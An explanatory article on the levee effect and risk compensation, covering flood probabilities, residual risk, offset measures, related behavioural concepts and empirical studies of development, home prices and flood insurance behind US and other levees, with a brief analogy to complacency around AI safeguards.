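# The levee effect and risk compensation: when safety measures breed complacency

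## Protection, residual risk and changed behaviour

A levee is a raised bank, usually of earth, that keeps floodwater off the land behind it. Since the 1960s, the United States' national flood insurance programme has used the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year as its benchmark, and it counts a levee as adequate if it can hold that flood back. Such a levee makes the people behind it safer, but it may also change how they behave. If they build more houses on the low ground and stop preparing for floods, a flood too big for the levee will do more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect, or the safe development paradox, and the idea goes back to the geographer Gilbert White's work on floods. Risk compensation is the broader idea that people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. Many economists call it the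 Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. In both cases, the practical question is how much of a measure's benefit remains after people react to it.

### What a 100-year levee stops

Engineers call the flood with a 1% annual chance the "100-year flood", because floods at least that large come once a century on average. The name misleads people. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), explains that a thousand years of records would show about ten such floods at irregular intervals, some 15 years apart or less and others 150 years or more. A flood last year does not lower the chance of one this year.

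The chance over a longer period follows from the annual one. A year with a 1% chance of the flood has a 99% chance of passing without it. The chance that thirty years in a row pass without it is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, which comes to about 0.74. What is left is the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%

The "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening each year, has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a hundred years. The "500-year flood", which has a 0.2% chance each year, has about a 6% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made the same calculation for levees in a 2013 report on flood insurance. Even if a levee can control the 100-year flood, there is a 26% chance that water will go over the top at least once in the next 30 years.

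Levees keep smaller floods in the river, which is very valuable because most floods are smaller ones. In the record floods of 2011, the levees on the lower Mississippi prevented more than $110 billion of damage, according to an official estimate cited by the National Academies. How much a levee stops depends on the flood it was designed for. *Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023) explains that a 50-year levee will not hold a 100-year flood, while a 500-year levee will hold that and considerably more.

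A levee's height only partly determines whether the land behind it floods. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019) lists four ways this can happen: the bank gives way before the water reaches the top; water pours over the top and washes the bank out; water pours over but leaves the bank standing; or a gate or pump breaks down or is operated wrongly. A breach generally does the most harm, and levees, unlike dams, seldom have a spillway to limit the damage once the water is too high. The American Geosciences Institute's *What Levees Do and Do Not Do* also mentions flooding from local rain, backed-up drains and groundwater, which can occur without water passing the levee.

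The level of the 1%, or 100-year, flood is also an estimate. For one stretch of the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS's 90% confidence interval ran from 20.6 to 22.85 feet, which is a wide range for anyone deciding how high to build. The true level also shifts over time, because paving, upstream building and changes in climate alter how much water reaches the river. A levee that met the standard when it was new can therefore fall below it later, even if its height stays the same.

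### Residual risk, exposure and expected loss

Residual risk is the risk that remains once a protective measure is in place, including the risk that the measure fails. The definition in *Residual risk* (2017), from the UN's disaster risk office, adds that communities must maintain their capacity for emergency response and recovery to deal with this risk. The National Academies worry that the word "protection" hides residual risk. People hear that a levee protects them against the 100-year flood and conclude that they are safe, but they can still be flooded if the levee fails or the water rises over it.

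If protection fails, the harm depends on exposure, meaning the people and property the hazard would reach. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* gives the usual formula in disaster research, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability (how easily the things in the way come to harm). If any of these is zero, there is no risk, which is why a levee that bursts onto empty land causes no disaster.

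For most purposes a shorter formula will do:

expected loss = probability of failure × loss if failure occurs

Insurers start from the same product of probability and damage. The National Research Council's *Insuring Properties Behind Levees* (2013) calls this the "pure premium", the amount an insurer must collect each year to cover average claims, before adding its costs and profit. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the US flood insurance programme, repeats the calculation for each height the water might reach, multiplying the probability of that height by the damage it would do to the building, and adds up the results.

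A safety measure lowers the chance of harm, but changes in behaviour can raise the amount of harm done. Suppose a riverside district has a 10% chance of flooding each year, and a flood there does $20 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1%, which lowers the expected loss to $200,000 if nothing else changes. Then builders fill the land behind the levee until a flood would do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is now $1 million a year, half of what it was before the levee. The district has still gained on average, though by much less than the engineers calculated, and any flood that does occur will do five times as much damage as before.

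The average and the worst case can therefore move in opposite directions. In this example, the levee stops lowering expected damage only if the loss from a flood reaches $200 million. Vinnakota and Ziff note that losses after water overtops a levee can match or exceed those the same flood would have caused without it. This does not settle whether the district is worse off overall, because the new houses have value to the people who live in them, and some would have been built without the levee.

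Changed behaviour can also make the harmful event itself more likely. A driver who trusts his brakes and follows the next car more closely raises the chance of a crash. Building upstream of a levee sends more rainwater into the river and raises the chance that water will overtop the levee.

### Measuring the offset

Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, put the reaction into a single number in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). He begins with the change in harm that engineers would expect if everybody went on behaving exactly as before. If crash calculations show that a redesigned guardrail makes drivers who hit it 10% less likely to die, the expected change is 10%. The actual change is the one that occurs on the road. Evans links the two through a feedback parameter, f:

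actual change = expected change × (1 + f)

When nobody changes their behaviour, f is 0 and the measure produces the full safety gain that engineers expected, while an f of −1 means it produces none. The offset is the share of the expected gain that is lost to changed behaviour. It equals −f, written as a percentage.

If a device is expected to cut deaths by 50% but cuts them by 45% in practice, then 45 = 50 × (1 + f), so f = −0.1 and the offset is 10%. If 1,000 people died each year before the device was introduced, it would save 450 lives a year instead of the 500 that engineers expected.

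| f | Offset | What the device does to deaths (expected cut: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10% | Cuts them by 55%, more than expected |
| 0 | 0% | Cuts them by 50% |
| −0.1 | 10% | Cuts them by 45% |
| −0.5 | 50% | Cuts them by 25% |
| −1 | 100% | No change |
| −1.2 | 120% | Raises them by 10%; the measure backfires |

An offset is easy to misread because it is a share of the expected gain, not of the deaths. The 50 lives in the example were a tenth of what a powerful device should have saved. If a weaker device had been expected to save 100 people and had saved only 50, the 50 lives not saved would have been an offset of 50%. A small change in behaviour can therefore produce a large offset if the measure was expected to have little effect.

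The number also depends on getting the expected change right. If the engineers were too hopeful, and the device could never have cut deaths by more than 45%, the calculation would still give an offset of 10% even though nobody had driven differently. Evans thought researchers could find f only by measuring it after a change had come into use, usually with great difficulty. He also thought it close to impossible that f would be exactly zero for any measure that road users know about, so he saw its size and sign as the matter to debate.

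Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it implies that people always give back some of the safety they gain. Their behaviour can also add to that gain. For example, fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen and so prompt more careful driving. He also objected that the term names a cause before anyone has shown one. The term is still in use, but his objection is a useful warning because quite different motives can offset a safety measure by the same amount.

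### Five reactions to protection

**Risk compensation** is riskier behaviour in response to a safety measure, which offsets some, all or more than all of its benefit. For example, a driver might fit winter tyres and then take icy bends faster. This need not be a mistake. In the economist's model that Evans describes, the driver weighs time saved against the danger of a crash, and because the tyres make every speed less dangerous, the best speed is now a little higher. The driver takes part of the improvement as a shorter journey and keeps the rest as safety. A pedestrian may still be worse off, since they get none of the time saved.

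The psychologist Gerald Wilde developed a much stronger claim, **risk homeostasis**, arguing that people hold a target level of risk and return to it after any safety improvement. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends on that target alone. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat, which turns up the heating when a window is opened until the room is back at the set temperature. In its example, smokers respond to a cigarette that is half as deadly by smoking twice as many. On this theory, the offset tends towards 100% in the long run unless something changes the target. People accept the risk by choice, not by mistake, because they get something they want in return. A lasting gap between the target and the actual risk can open only if they consistently misjudge the danger.

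Writers often confuse risk compensation with risk homeostasis. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) say that compensation is observable behaviour, whereas homeostasis is a proposed psychological explanation for it. They add that compensation is a matter of degree. Evidence that people compensate a little therefore does not show that they compensate fully.

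**Moral hazard** means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A homeowner with flood insurance leaves an expensive boiler in the basement, though she would have moved it upstairs if she had to pay for a replacement herself. Unlike a levee, her policy only moves the cost of a flood and does not hold back any water. She may understand the danger perfectly well. Penn LDI, a health economics institute, quotes the economist Mark Pauly, who wrote in 1968 that insured patients seek more medical care because of "rational economic behavior", not "moral perfidy".

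**The lulling effect** is a fall in precautions that occurs when people overestimate how much a safety device protects them. From 1972 the US government required caps that children would find hard to open on aspirin and some other medicines. *The Lulling Effect* (1984), by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, describes how parents might leave such bottles within reach because the caps are supposedly "child proof". If a cap would stop 80 children in 100, a parent could reasonably relax somewhat, but a parent who thinks it would stop 99 will relax too much. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi also allows for a spillover, in which parents become careless with products that have no safety cap.

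**Automation complacency** is a decline in a supervisor's attention to a system that nearly always works. A control-room operator whose automatic shutdown system has worked every day for three years starts doing paperwork during the shift and glances at the panel less and less. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), locate the problem in jobs where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Attention is limited, so it can make sense to give less of it to something that almost never fails. This becomes a mistake when the operator checks less often than the possible harm from a missed failure justifies, and he may drift into that without deciding to.

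These reactions overlap in practice. A family behind a levee might build an extension because floods are now rare, count on government aid if one comes, and wrongly believe that the levee will stop every flood. Better information would correct only the last of these. The family could fully understand the risk and still build for the other two reasons, unless prices or rules changed.

AI safeguards are measures developers use to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring what it does or isolating it from the internet. A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what protections each requires. Neither removes the risk of a rare and very large failure. Part of the safety they provide could also be lost if companies respond to them by releasing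 more dangerous systems, or if regulators and the public respond by paying less attention.

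## How a levee leads to building behind it

In 1936 Congress made flood control a national task and paid the Army Corps of Engineers to build embankments and floodwalls across the country. According to Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, these works protected 5% of the land in the United States. Gilbert White, who submitted his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago in 1942, thought that walls were only one of many ways to live with floods. A profile from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, White (1945) also considered raising the land, moving people out when a flood was forecast, changing crops, zoning and public relief. More than twenty years before the United States introduced national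 flood insurance, he asked whether it was practicable.

Later researchers trace the levee effect to this thesis. In the 1950s, White and five colleagues studied how American towns had spread over their floodplains. By then the country had spent $4 billion since 1936 to reduce flood danger, according to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*.

The other common name for the effect, the "safe development paradox", came from the study of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005 when the city's levees failed. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, attributed the size of the losses to two paradoxes. In the safe development paradox, the federal government tries to make hazardous land safer and in doing so greatly increases the damage a catastrophe can do. In the "local government paradox", local officials pay too little attention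 to limiting that damage, even though their own citizens suffer most of it. Burby wanted the federal insurance programme to cover whole communities instead of individual owners, to give town councils a direct reason to care where they allowed houses.

White and Burby focused mainly on how people respond to a levee. Hydrologists have since also studied how the river changes in response to people. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, treated a town and its river as one system in which floods change where people live and are changed by what people build.

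### From fewer floods to more houses

A levee stops small floods, so a river that used to put water in the streets every ten years or so now stays within its banks for decades. Without those floods, residents lose the main way they learn about the danger. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, in which 90% named past floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk and only 5% mentioned official information.

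In the 2013 model, a community's awareness of flooding jumps after each flood and then halves about every 15 years. Roughly 60% of it remains after ten years, and less than 1% after a hundred. If a levee reduces flooding from once every ten years on average to once every hundred, a town that usually remembered its last flood will usually have forgotten it. The model also assumes that raising a levee after a flood halves the jump in awareness, because people believe the problem has been dealt with. Frequent floods can instead keep awareness high. *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015) describes communities that respond to a flood by setting up warning systems, running awareness programmes and changing how they use land.

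In the United States, official maps also help people forget the flood risk. The federal flood insurance programme maps the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and since 1973 owners in that zone have had to buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. Once a levee meets the programme's standard, the land behind it is removed from the zone and its owners no longer have to buy insurance. The levee has reduced their risk, perhaps by a lot, but the map shows only that their land is now outside the zone. They also stop getting a yearly insurance bill, which had reminded them that the river could flood.

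A levee raises the value of the land behind it. Floodplains are flat, fertile and close to transport, and flooding was the main thing keeping their price down. Bradt and Aldy (2025) found in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* that buyers pay a few per cent more for houses behind new levees. Nearby homes outside the levee lose value because it makes their flooding worse. A farmer whose wet field was worth little can now sell it for housing.

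Most of the people who decide whether to build behind a levee will have left or been paid before it fails. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of arriving in the two years a developer might take to sell the houses, and about a 4% chance of arriving during a mayor's four-year term. The town also collects property tax on every new house, and in many places it needs that money for the levee. Fan's *Levees and levies* describes a loop in which property taxes pay for upkeep, upkeep lowers the risk of failure, and lower risk supports the house prices on which the taxes depend. But if prices fall, the town has less to spend on the levee, the levee gets worse, and prices fall again.

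The costs of a failure fall largely on other people: the families who bought the houses, the neighbours who get the displaced water, and taxpayers across the country who pay for rescue and rebuilding. A brief that the Mercatus Center published after Katrina objected to the taxpayers' share, arguing that when Washington reimburses losses, people invest more in places prone to disaster (a form of moral hazard), and the next round of protection and repayment costs more.

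### An imaginary town and a real one

Di Baldassarre and colleagues combined several of these links in a simulation of an imaginary village, WetTown, over 2,000 years. The village earns more the closer it is to the river, so it moves closer whenever memories of flooding are weak. After a flood, it moves away, raises its levees, or both. The researchers ran the simulation three times with the same sequence of high water, changing only the price of levees.

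When levees were too expensive to build, every high water flooded the village but destroyed only a modest share of it. After about a thousand years, the village settled at a fairly stable distance from the river. When levees were cheap, floods were few but catastrophic. At a middle price, the village could first afford a levee around year 700. Floods then became rarer but worse, partly because people had moved closer to the river and partly because the levees raised the water.

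How much the village with cheap levees grew depended on how quickly they decayed. If they lost half their height over 200 years, it grew the least of the three villages because floods kept setting it back. If they lost only 5%, it grew the most, although its rare floods were still the most destructive. The model therefore doesn't show that levees are harmful in general, and a town that maintains its levees well may end up richer despite an occasional disaster.

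Much of this behaviour follows from the model's assumptions. The researchers chose how fast people forget and how strongly levees raise the water. They call the model an "educated hypothesis" about how such systems work in general, so no one should use it to predict a particular town's future. They also describe a real town whose history looks similar. At Occhiobello, on the river Po in Italy, levees and population grew together until the Second World War interrupted the growth. In 1951 a levee failed, and the flood cut the population much more sharply. The authorities then built higher levees, and the town began to grow again. A disaster therefore need not end the cycle, although one town's history is not enough to tell how much of its growth was due to the levees.

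### When new building cancels the gain

Enough building behind a levee can undo its benefit. Suppose 100 homes stand on a floodplain with a 10% chance of flooding each year, and a flood does $50,000 of damage to each home. One flood costs $5 million, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year.

Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 1%. It also makes the floods that do happen deeper, because only a very high river can get past it and because a river that can't spread out rises further. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite a study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa that found generally large increases in high water where there were levees. If each of the 100 homes now loses $150,000 in a flood instead of $50,000, the expected loss is 1% of $15 million, or $150,000 a year, which is $350,000 a year less than without the levee.

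Every new home adds $1,500 a year to the expected loss (1% of $150,000). The saving is therefore gone when

number of homes × $1,500 = $500,000

which gives about 333 homes. At that point the town's expected loss is back where it began, but a single flood costs $50 million instead of $5 million.

| Homes behind the levee | Expected loss per year | Cost of one flood | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before the levee | $500,000 | $5 million | – |
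| 100 | $150,000 | $15 million | 0% |
| 200 | $300,000 | $30 million | 43% |
| 333 | $500,000 | $50 million | 100% |
| 400 | $600,000 | $60 million | 129% |

The town can reach 333 homes without anyone feeling less safe, because each original family's expected loss has fallen from $5,000 a year to $1,500 and stays there however many neighbours arrive. The total rises because more families are exposed. The chance that no flood comes over the levee in thirty years is about 74%, so most towns like this one could more than triple in size and go that long without a flood that makes them regret it.

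The new homes also make a higher levee easier to justify. Suppose the town could raise the bank and cut the yearly chance of a flood from 1% to 0.2%, at a cost of $250,000 a year. This would save an average of $120,000 a year with 100 homes, which is less than it costs, but $400,000 with 333 homes. Growth has a similar effect in WetTown, where damage increases with the town's area but the cost of a levee increases only with the length of the edge to protect. A town four times as large stands to lose four times as much but needs a levee only about twice as long.

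Each higher levee makes the land behind it more attractive again. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018), in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, call the result a "lock-in". The Netherlands has levees built for floods that occur once in 500 to 10,000 years on average, and the urban area that a flood could reach there grew sixfold during the twentieth century. A rich country can keep this up, but Di Baldassarre and colleagues warn that it may be unsustainable elsewhere because large works need regular money for upkeep. They also warn that such works can distribute risk unfairly.

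### Why a government builds the next levee anyway

If a government that foresaw this announced that it would protect the existing homes and no others, nobody would believe it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why, using the example of a floodplain. Suppose it is best for society if nobody builds there, but once houses are built, it is best to protect them. People who expect the government to do what is best will build the houses, and the government will then build the levee.

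In an invented example, a hundred families would each gain $20,000 from living by the river instead of up the hill, but without a levee each could expect $50,000 of flood losses over the years. A levee that prevented those losses would cost taxpayers $4 million. If the families are sure that no levee will come, they stay up the hill and there are no flood losses. If they expect one, they build by the river. The government then builds the levee, because $4 million is less than the $5 million of flood losses it would prevent. The families gain $2 million and taxpayers pay $4 million, so the country is $2 million worse off than if the floodplain had stayed empty.

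One family by the river would get no levee, because it would cost $4 million to prevent a $50,000 loss. In this example the levee becomes worthwhile only above 80 homes, so each family's bet depends on others making it too. A large developer has an advantage over a single household because one project can bring in enough homes to pass the threshold.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers the whole future at every step and makes the best choice from where things stand. But by then the houses exist, so it treats them as a fact and ignores that people built them because they expected its decision. Kydland and Prescott call such a policy "consistent", meaning only that the government never has a reason to depart from it later. A consistent policy can still be worse than one that the government would be tempted to break.

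The solution is to remove the government's later choice about whether to help people who build on the floodplain. Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building there. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses a harsher rule, "no flood relief, period", as an illustration. A building ban is probably easier to keep because it applies before anyone is in danger, while a rule against relief would require the government to refuse help to people stranded by a flood.

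### What commitment changes in a simulated city

To estimate how much difference such a commitment could make, Ouazad and Kahn built a model of a city divided into neighbourhoods and fitted it to census data from 1940 to 2010, using St Louis, Missouri, as their main case. In the model, households choose where to live by weighing prices, local attractions, who already lives there, what they expect to happen later and the cost of moving. Developers build where demand is high enough. Each decade the government decides which neighbourhoods to protect, within a budget that must last the whole period, and levees decay unless maintained.

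The researchers then compared two governments that both want to make residents as well off as possible. The first commits to its entire plan at the start. It builds a levee and gradually lets it decay, because a promise to maintain it would draw more people onto the floodplain. The second makes a new decision every decade. It finds people living behind the levee, concludes that they are worth protecting and invests again. Households move in because they expect this continued investment.

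The government that cannot commit builds a much larger levee system than the one that can. The probability that a neighbourhood lies behind a levee is 1.34%, nearly three times the 0.46% under commitment. Three to four times as many people move into the floodplain, households live nearer the rivers, and prices behind the levees rise further.

A second simulation shows why early decisions matter. Ouazad and Kahn gave the city a levee that lasted one decade and then vanished. Prices in the protected area stayed high long after the levee was gone, because people like to live where others already live and because moving is costly. White households were better off at first but worse off from the third decade on. Black households were worse off from the second decade, as newcomers bid up prices on the floodplain. Ouazad and Kahn call this a spatial version of the Peltzman effect. They also found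 that the real levees around St Louis encouraged the city to sprawl by protecting a lot of thinly populated land. A design that favoured the crowded districts near the centre would have raised prices by 7% instead of 19% and left residents better off.

The threefold to fourfold difference comes from one simulated city, and it would change with the assumptions about how easily people move and how well they predict policy. The historical data behind the model are also mixed, since some of Ouazad and Kahn's estimates show levees making neighbourhoods denser and others show the reverse. Full commitment may be more than any real government can manage, because it means letting a levee crumble with people living behind it. The direction of the result seems more secure than its size, because it requires only that people expect governments to protect places where houses have been built, as governments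 in the United States often have.

The households in this model know exactly how likely a flood is and that levees decay, yet the levee effect still appears and the floodplain becomes crowded. The WetTown model also produces a crowded floodplain, but there people move to the river because they have forgotten the danger of flooding.

### A mistake or a sensible use of safer land

People who buy new houses behind a levee may believe that it has ended the danger, or they may know that a risk remains and have decided that the place is worth it. In the worked example, a new home adds $1,500 a year to expected flood losses. If a family values the site at $3,000 a year more than the best alternative, because it is near work or has better soil, building there is a gain even after counting the floods. If the buyers have weighed the risk in this way, the 233 new homes that bring the expected loss back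 to $500,000 are a benefit of the levee. Di Baldassarre and colleagues accept in their 2018 paper that planners often intend such growth and include it in their calculations, but add that in other places it goes well beyond the plans.

On the second reading, a family can also choose sensibly and still leave the country worse off. Suppose flood damage to a house averages $1,500 a year and the government covers 80% of any loss. The family's own share is only $300 a year, so it will build on a site that it values at $500 a year. The country loses $1,000 a year on the house, which is the difference between the damage and the site's value to the family.

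Counting houses will not show which reading is right. Di Baldassarre and colleagues suggest comparing two adjacent areas, one with a levee and one without. If the areas were alike to begin with, and the levee did not draw houses away from the unprotected area or push water onto it, the comparison would help to show whether the levee caused the building, but not what the buyers were thinking.

House prices can also help show whether buyers overestimate a levee's protection. The levee in the example cuts a home's expected loss from $5,000 to $1,500 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent saving of $3,500 a year is worth $70,000 today, so buyers who understand the levee should pay about that much extra for a house behind it. Buyers who think it stops every flood will expect to save $5,000 a year and pay up to $100,000 extra. A premium well above $70,000 would therefore suggest that buyers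 overestimate the levee. The test is weaker if buyers expect public aid. Someone who believes the levee is infallible, but who would otherwise have counted on the government to pay 30% of any flood loss, would also offer $70,000, because the levee would save them only $3,500 a year.

Researchers could test this more directly by telling a random half of the people looking at houses behind a levee that there is a 26% chance of water coming over it during a 30-year mortgage, and how deep the water would be. If these people bid less or look elsewhere, they had been underestimating the risk. If they don't change their plans, and can repeat the figures correctly when asked, they had probably already accepted the risk or expect someone else to pay.

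A survey that Di Baldassarre and colleagues conducted in 2018 suggests that at least some people misjudge the remaining flood risk. Residents of four communities in north-eastern Italy rated their agreement with statements about their flood defences from 1 to 5. The claim that the works made people feel safe scored 4.49, but residents could agree with that whether or not they misjudged the risk. The claim that the works eliminated the possibility of serious damage, which no levee can do, scored 3.92. Findings from elsewhere are harder to reconcile with such misjudgement. Many people in the Netherlands do not know how strong their levees are, so it is unclear how the exact level of protection could have influenced them. In Germany and France, some researchers found that households in protected areas took more precautions than those in unprotected areas, which is hard to explain if the levees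 had led them to believe that the danger was over.

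## What studies of levees have measured

In the United States, builders put up houses faster behind new levees than on comparable land without them. Home prices there rise slightly, and fewer households buy flood insurance. Researchers are much less certain how often the extra building adds more to flood losses than the levee prevents. Nobody can observe how large a town would have grown without its levee, so studies that estimate total losses rely mostly on simulations.

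### House-building behind new levees

In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the levee effect across thousands of American levee systems. They took construction dates from the Army Corps of Engineers' National Levee Database and about 70 years of annual land-use maps from the USGS. They then aligned the levees by year of construction, added together the urban land behind them, and compared how fast it grew before and after that year. Urban land grew 62% faster after construction.

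American cities were spreading throughout this period, so some of the acceleration might have happened without the levees. To allow for this, Ding and colleagues also measured urban growth across the surrounding counties. Growth accelerated more in the protected floodplains than across the counties, and only that difference can reasonably be credited to the levees. The average also combines very different results. In some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built, and in others it followed no smooth pattern. The effect was stronger in the central and western states.

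Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimated that levees increased house-building by more than 50%. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in house-building where a levee went up with the change over the same years where none did. Suppose construction rises from 20 to 45 houses a year behind a levee, and from 20 to 30 in similar places without one. General growth explains the rise to 30, and the other 15 houses are the levee's estimated effect, a 50% increase over the 30 expected without it. In the study, the effect was still detectable decades later but had shrunk, perhaps because builders had used up the best plots.

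A levee can also raise exposure by attracting more expensive houses. In *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, Longenecker (2019) applied the same method to property records from American cities and found that levees were associated with a rise in the total value of homes at risk.

A levee from the 1960s runs along only the right bank of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which allows an unusually clean comparison between protected and unprotected areas. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) found that population density in a protected district on that bank rose by 22 people per square kilometre each year over about three decades, compared with 10 in an unprotected district on the opposite bank. The protected district was denser to begin with, so the proportional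 gap is smaller, with growth of roughly 60% against just under 40%.

Ferdous and colleagues also compared two towns on the protected bank, Sirajganj and Gaibandha, which had grown at similar rates before the levee. In the 1990s the authorities raised and reinforced the levee at Sirajganj, which has since grown faster than Gaibandha. The similar early growth makes it less likely that Sirajganj was already the more attractive town. But with only two towns, a new factory or road in one of them could also explain the difference in growth.

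### Fewer homes on the mapped floodplain

Recent figures for the whole United States seem to point the other way. Agopian, Hino and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences*, studied 18,548 communities between 2001 and 2019. They divided the share of new homes that went onto the floodplain by the share of buildable land that lies there:

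5.4% of new homes ÷ 11.0% of buildable land ≈ 0.49

A score of 1 would mean that builders had chosen sites at random. Builders put 844,000 homes on floodplains nationwide in those years, about half the 1.7 million that random building would have produced. Among communities with any new homes, 87% scored below 1. Florida had 398,000 of the floodplain homes but scored only 0.52, because so much of the state's land can flood.

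This result is compatible with a strong levee effect, because Agopian and colleagues define the floodplain as the official 1% flood zone, which leaves out land behind levees that meet the federal standard. If a town's levee meets the standard and developers then build 500 homes behind it, the town's score improves, even though a large enough flood could still reach them all. The study is good evidence that builders avoid land the government has officially marked as dangerous, but it provides little evidence about how they treat land removed from the flood zone because of a levee.

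The boundary of a flood zone may itself make people feel safe just outside it. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24% of all developed land in the country lies outside the zone but within 250 metres of its boundary. This figure can't show by itself that the boundary attracts building, because it may partly reflect towns that grew up beside rivers long before anyone mapped flood zones. The land just outside the boundary is not safe. Grist's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) notes that three-quarters of the homes damaged around Houston by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 were outside the official flood zones.

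### Whether levees cause the growth

Governments may build levees in places that would have grown anyway. Since 1936, the Army Corps has been expected to show that a flood project's benefits exceed its costs, which is easier beside an expanding city than beside empty fields. If planners choose such places, researchers will find faster growth after construction even if the levees contribute nothing to it.

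The American studies of building reduce this problem but don't remove it. A county-wide comparison accounts for regional growth, but planners could still have picked the part of the county where developers were already buying land. Difference-in-differences works only if the places with and without a new levee would otherwise have followed the same trend. The comparison of Bangladeshi towns comes closest to showing this directly, because their populations grew at a similar pace for decades before the levee.

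People also build on dangerous land where levees play no obvious part. Lin, McDermott and Michaels examined housing along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States. The homes standing in 1990 reflected a history of avoiding land prone to flooding and rising seas. Between 1990 and 2010, however, net new building was about as common on that land as on safer land, and in densely built areas it was more common on the risky land. They argue that public aid and poor information can't easily explain this pattern by themselves, and that people accept the risk to live near a city. People may therefore blame a levee beside a growing city for houses that would have been built without it.

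Other public works can have the same effect as a levee. *Sea Level Rise and Coastal Infrastructure* (2026) compares coastal properties on either side of the line where public sewers end. Land with sewer access was worth 30% more per acre, and the sewers led to more building exposed to flooding. If a town builds a levee and then extends its roads and sewers behind it, a before-and-after estimate of the levee's effect will include the effects of the roads and sewers.

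Even a sound causal estimate may not measure how much a levee adds to the total number of houses. Suppose two neighbouring areas would each have gained 100 houses, but a levee in one leads 20 buyers to choose that area over the other. The protected area gains 120 houses and the unprotected area gains 80. Researchers comparing the two would find 50% more building behind the levee, although the total is still 200 houses.

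If those 20 buyers would otherwise have lived on higher ground, the levee has put 20 more houses within reach of a flood. But if they would have chosen an unprotected floodplain, the levee has probably made them safer. There is fairly strong evidence that levees attract building to the land they protect, but weaker evidence on how much they increase the number of people a flood could reach.

A flood does not reliably reverse the growth either. *The failed-levee effect* finds that US counties with more flood damage had more population growth. A closer study of the land along the Mississippi that flooded in 1993 found no significant link, though in the raw figures growth appeared to slow just after the flood and pick up about a decade later. County totals can miss local moves, since people may leave the flooded streets while others arrive on higher ground a few miles away.

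### Home prices

*Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* estimates that homes behind new levees gain 3–4% in value and that nearby homes outside them lose 1–5%. Bradt and Aldy compared successive sales of the same properties, which keeps differences between houses from distorting the result.

A 3–4% gain on a $300,000 house is $9,000 to $12,000. At a 5% interest rate, buyers who pay this are acting as if the levee saves them about $450 to $600 a year. That estimate would be too high for a house that seldom flooded before the levee, and far too low for one that used to lose thousands of dollars a year to flooding. Such a small average premium doesn't suggest that buyers in general think levees are infallible, but a proper test would require estimating the true saving at each address.

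A 2023 draft of the same study added up the effects of levees that the Army Corps had built since 1990. Protected homes had gained $862 million in value, while homes exposed to the water the levees displaced had lost $631 million. These losses cancel most of the gain, but they are not part of the offset because they don't come from changed behaviour. In 30% of the projects, some of this harm fell on a different county from the one the levee protected, so the local officials who press for a levee can often ignore part of its cost.

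Most of the levee projects for which Bradt and Aldy could find construction costs had cost more than their estimated benefits. The calculation omits important costs and benefits, including maintenance costs and wider benefits to the regional economy. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the federal aim of choosing projects whose benefits are at least 2.5 times their costs.

### Flood insurance

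Vinnakota and Ziff studied how 165 levees changed the share of households with flood insurance. They compared places that had just got a levee with places that would get one at least four years later. This avoids comparing places that get levees with places that never do, which may differ in wealth or distance from a river. After construction, the share of insured households fell by 1.6 percentage points from 8%, a drop of one-fifth. The estimate is imprecise, and the data would also fit a drop of anywhere from almost nothing to about 3 points.

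Much of this drop probably came from households that gave up insurance or decided not to buy it. New uninsured homes also lower the insured share, but the number of homes would have to rise by 25% for them alone to bring it from 8% down to 6.4%, and the study covers only the three years after levee construction.

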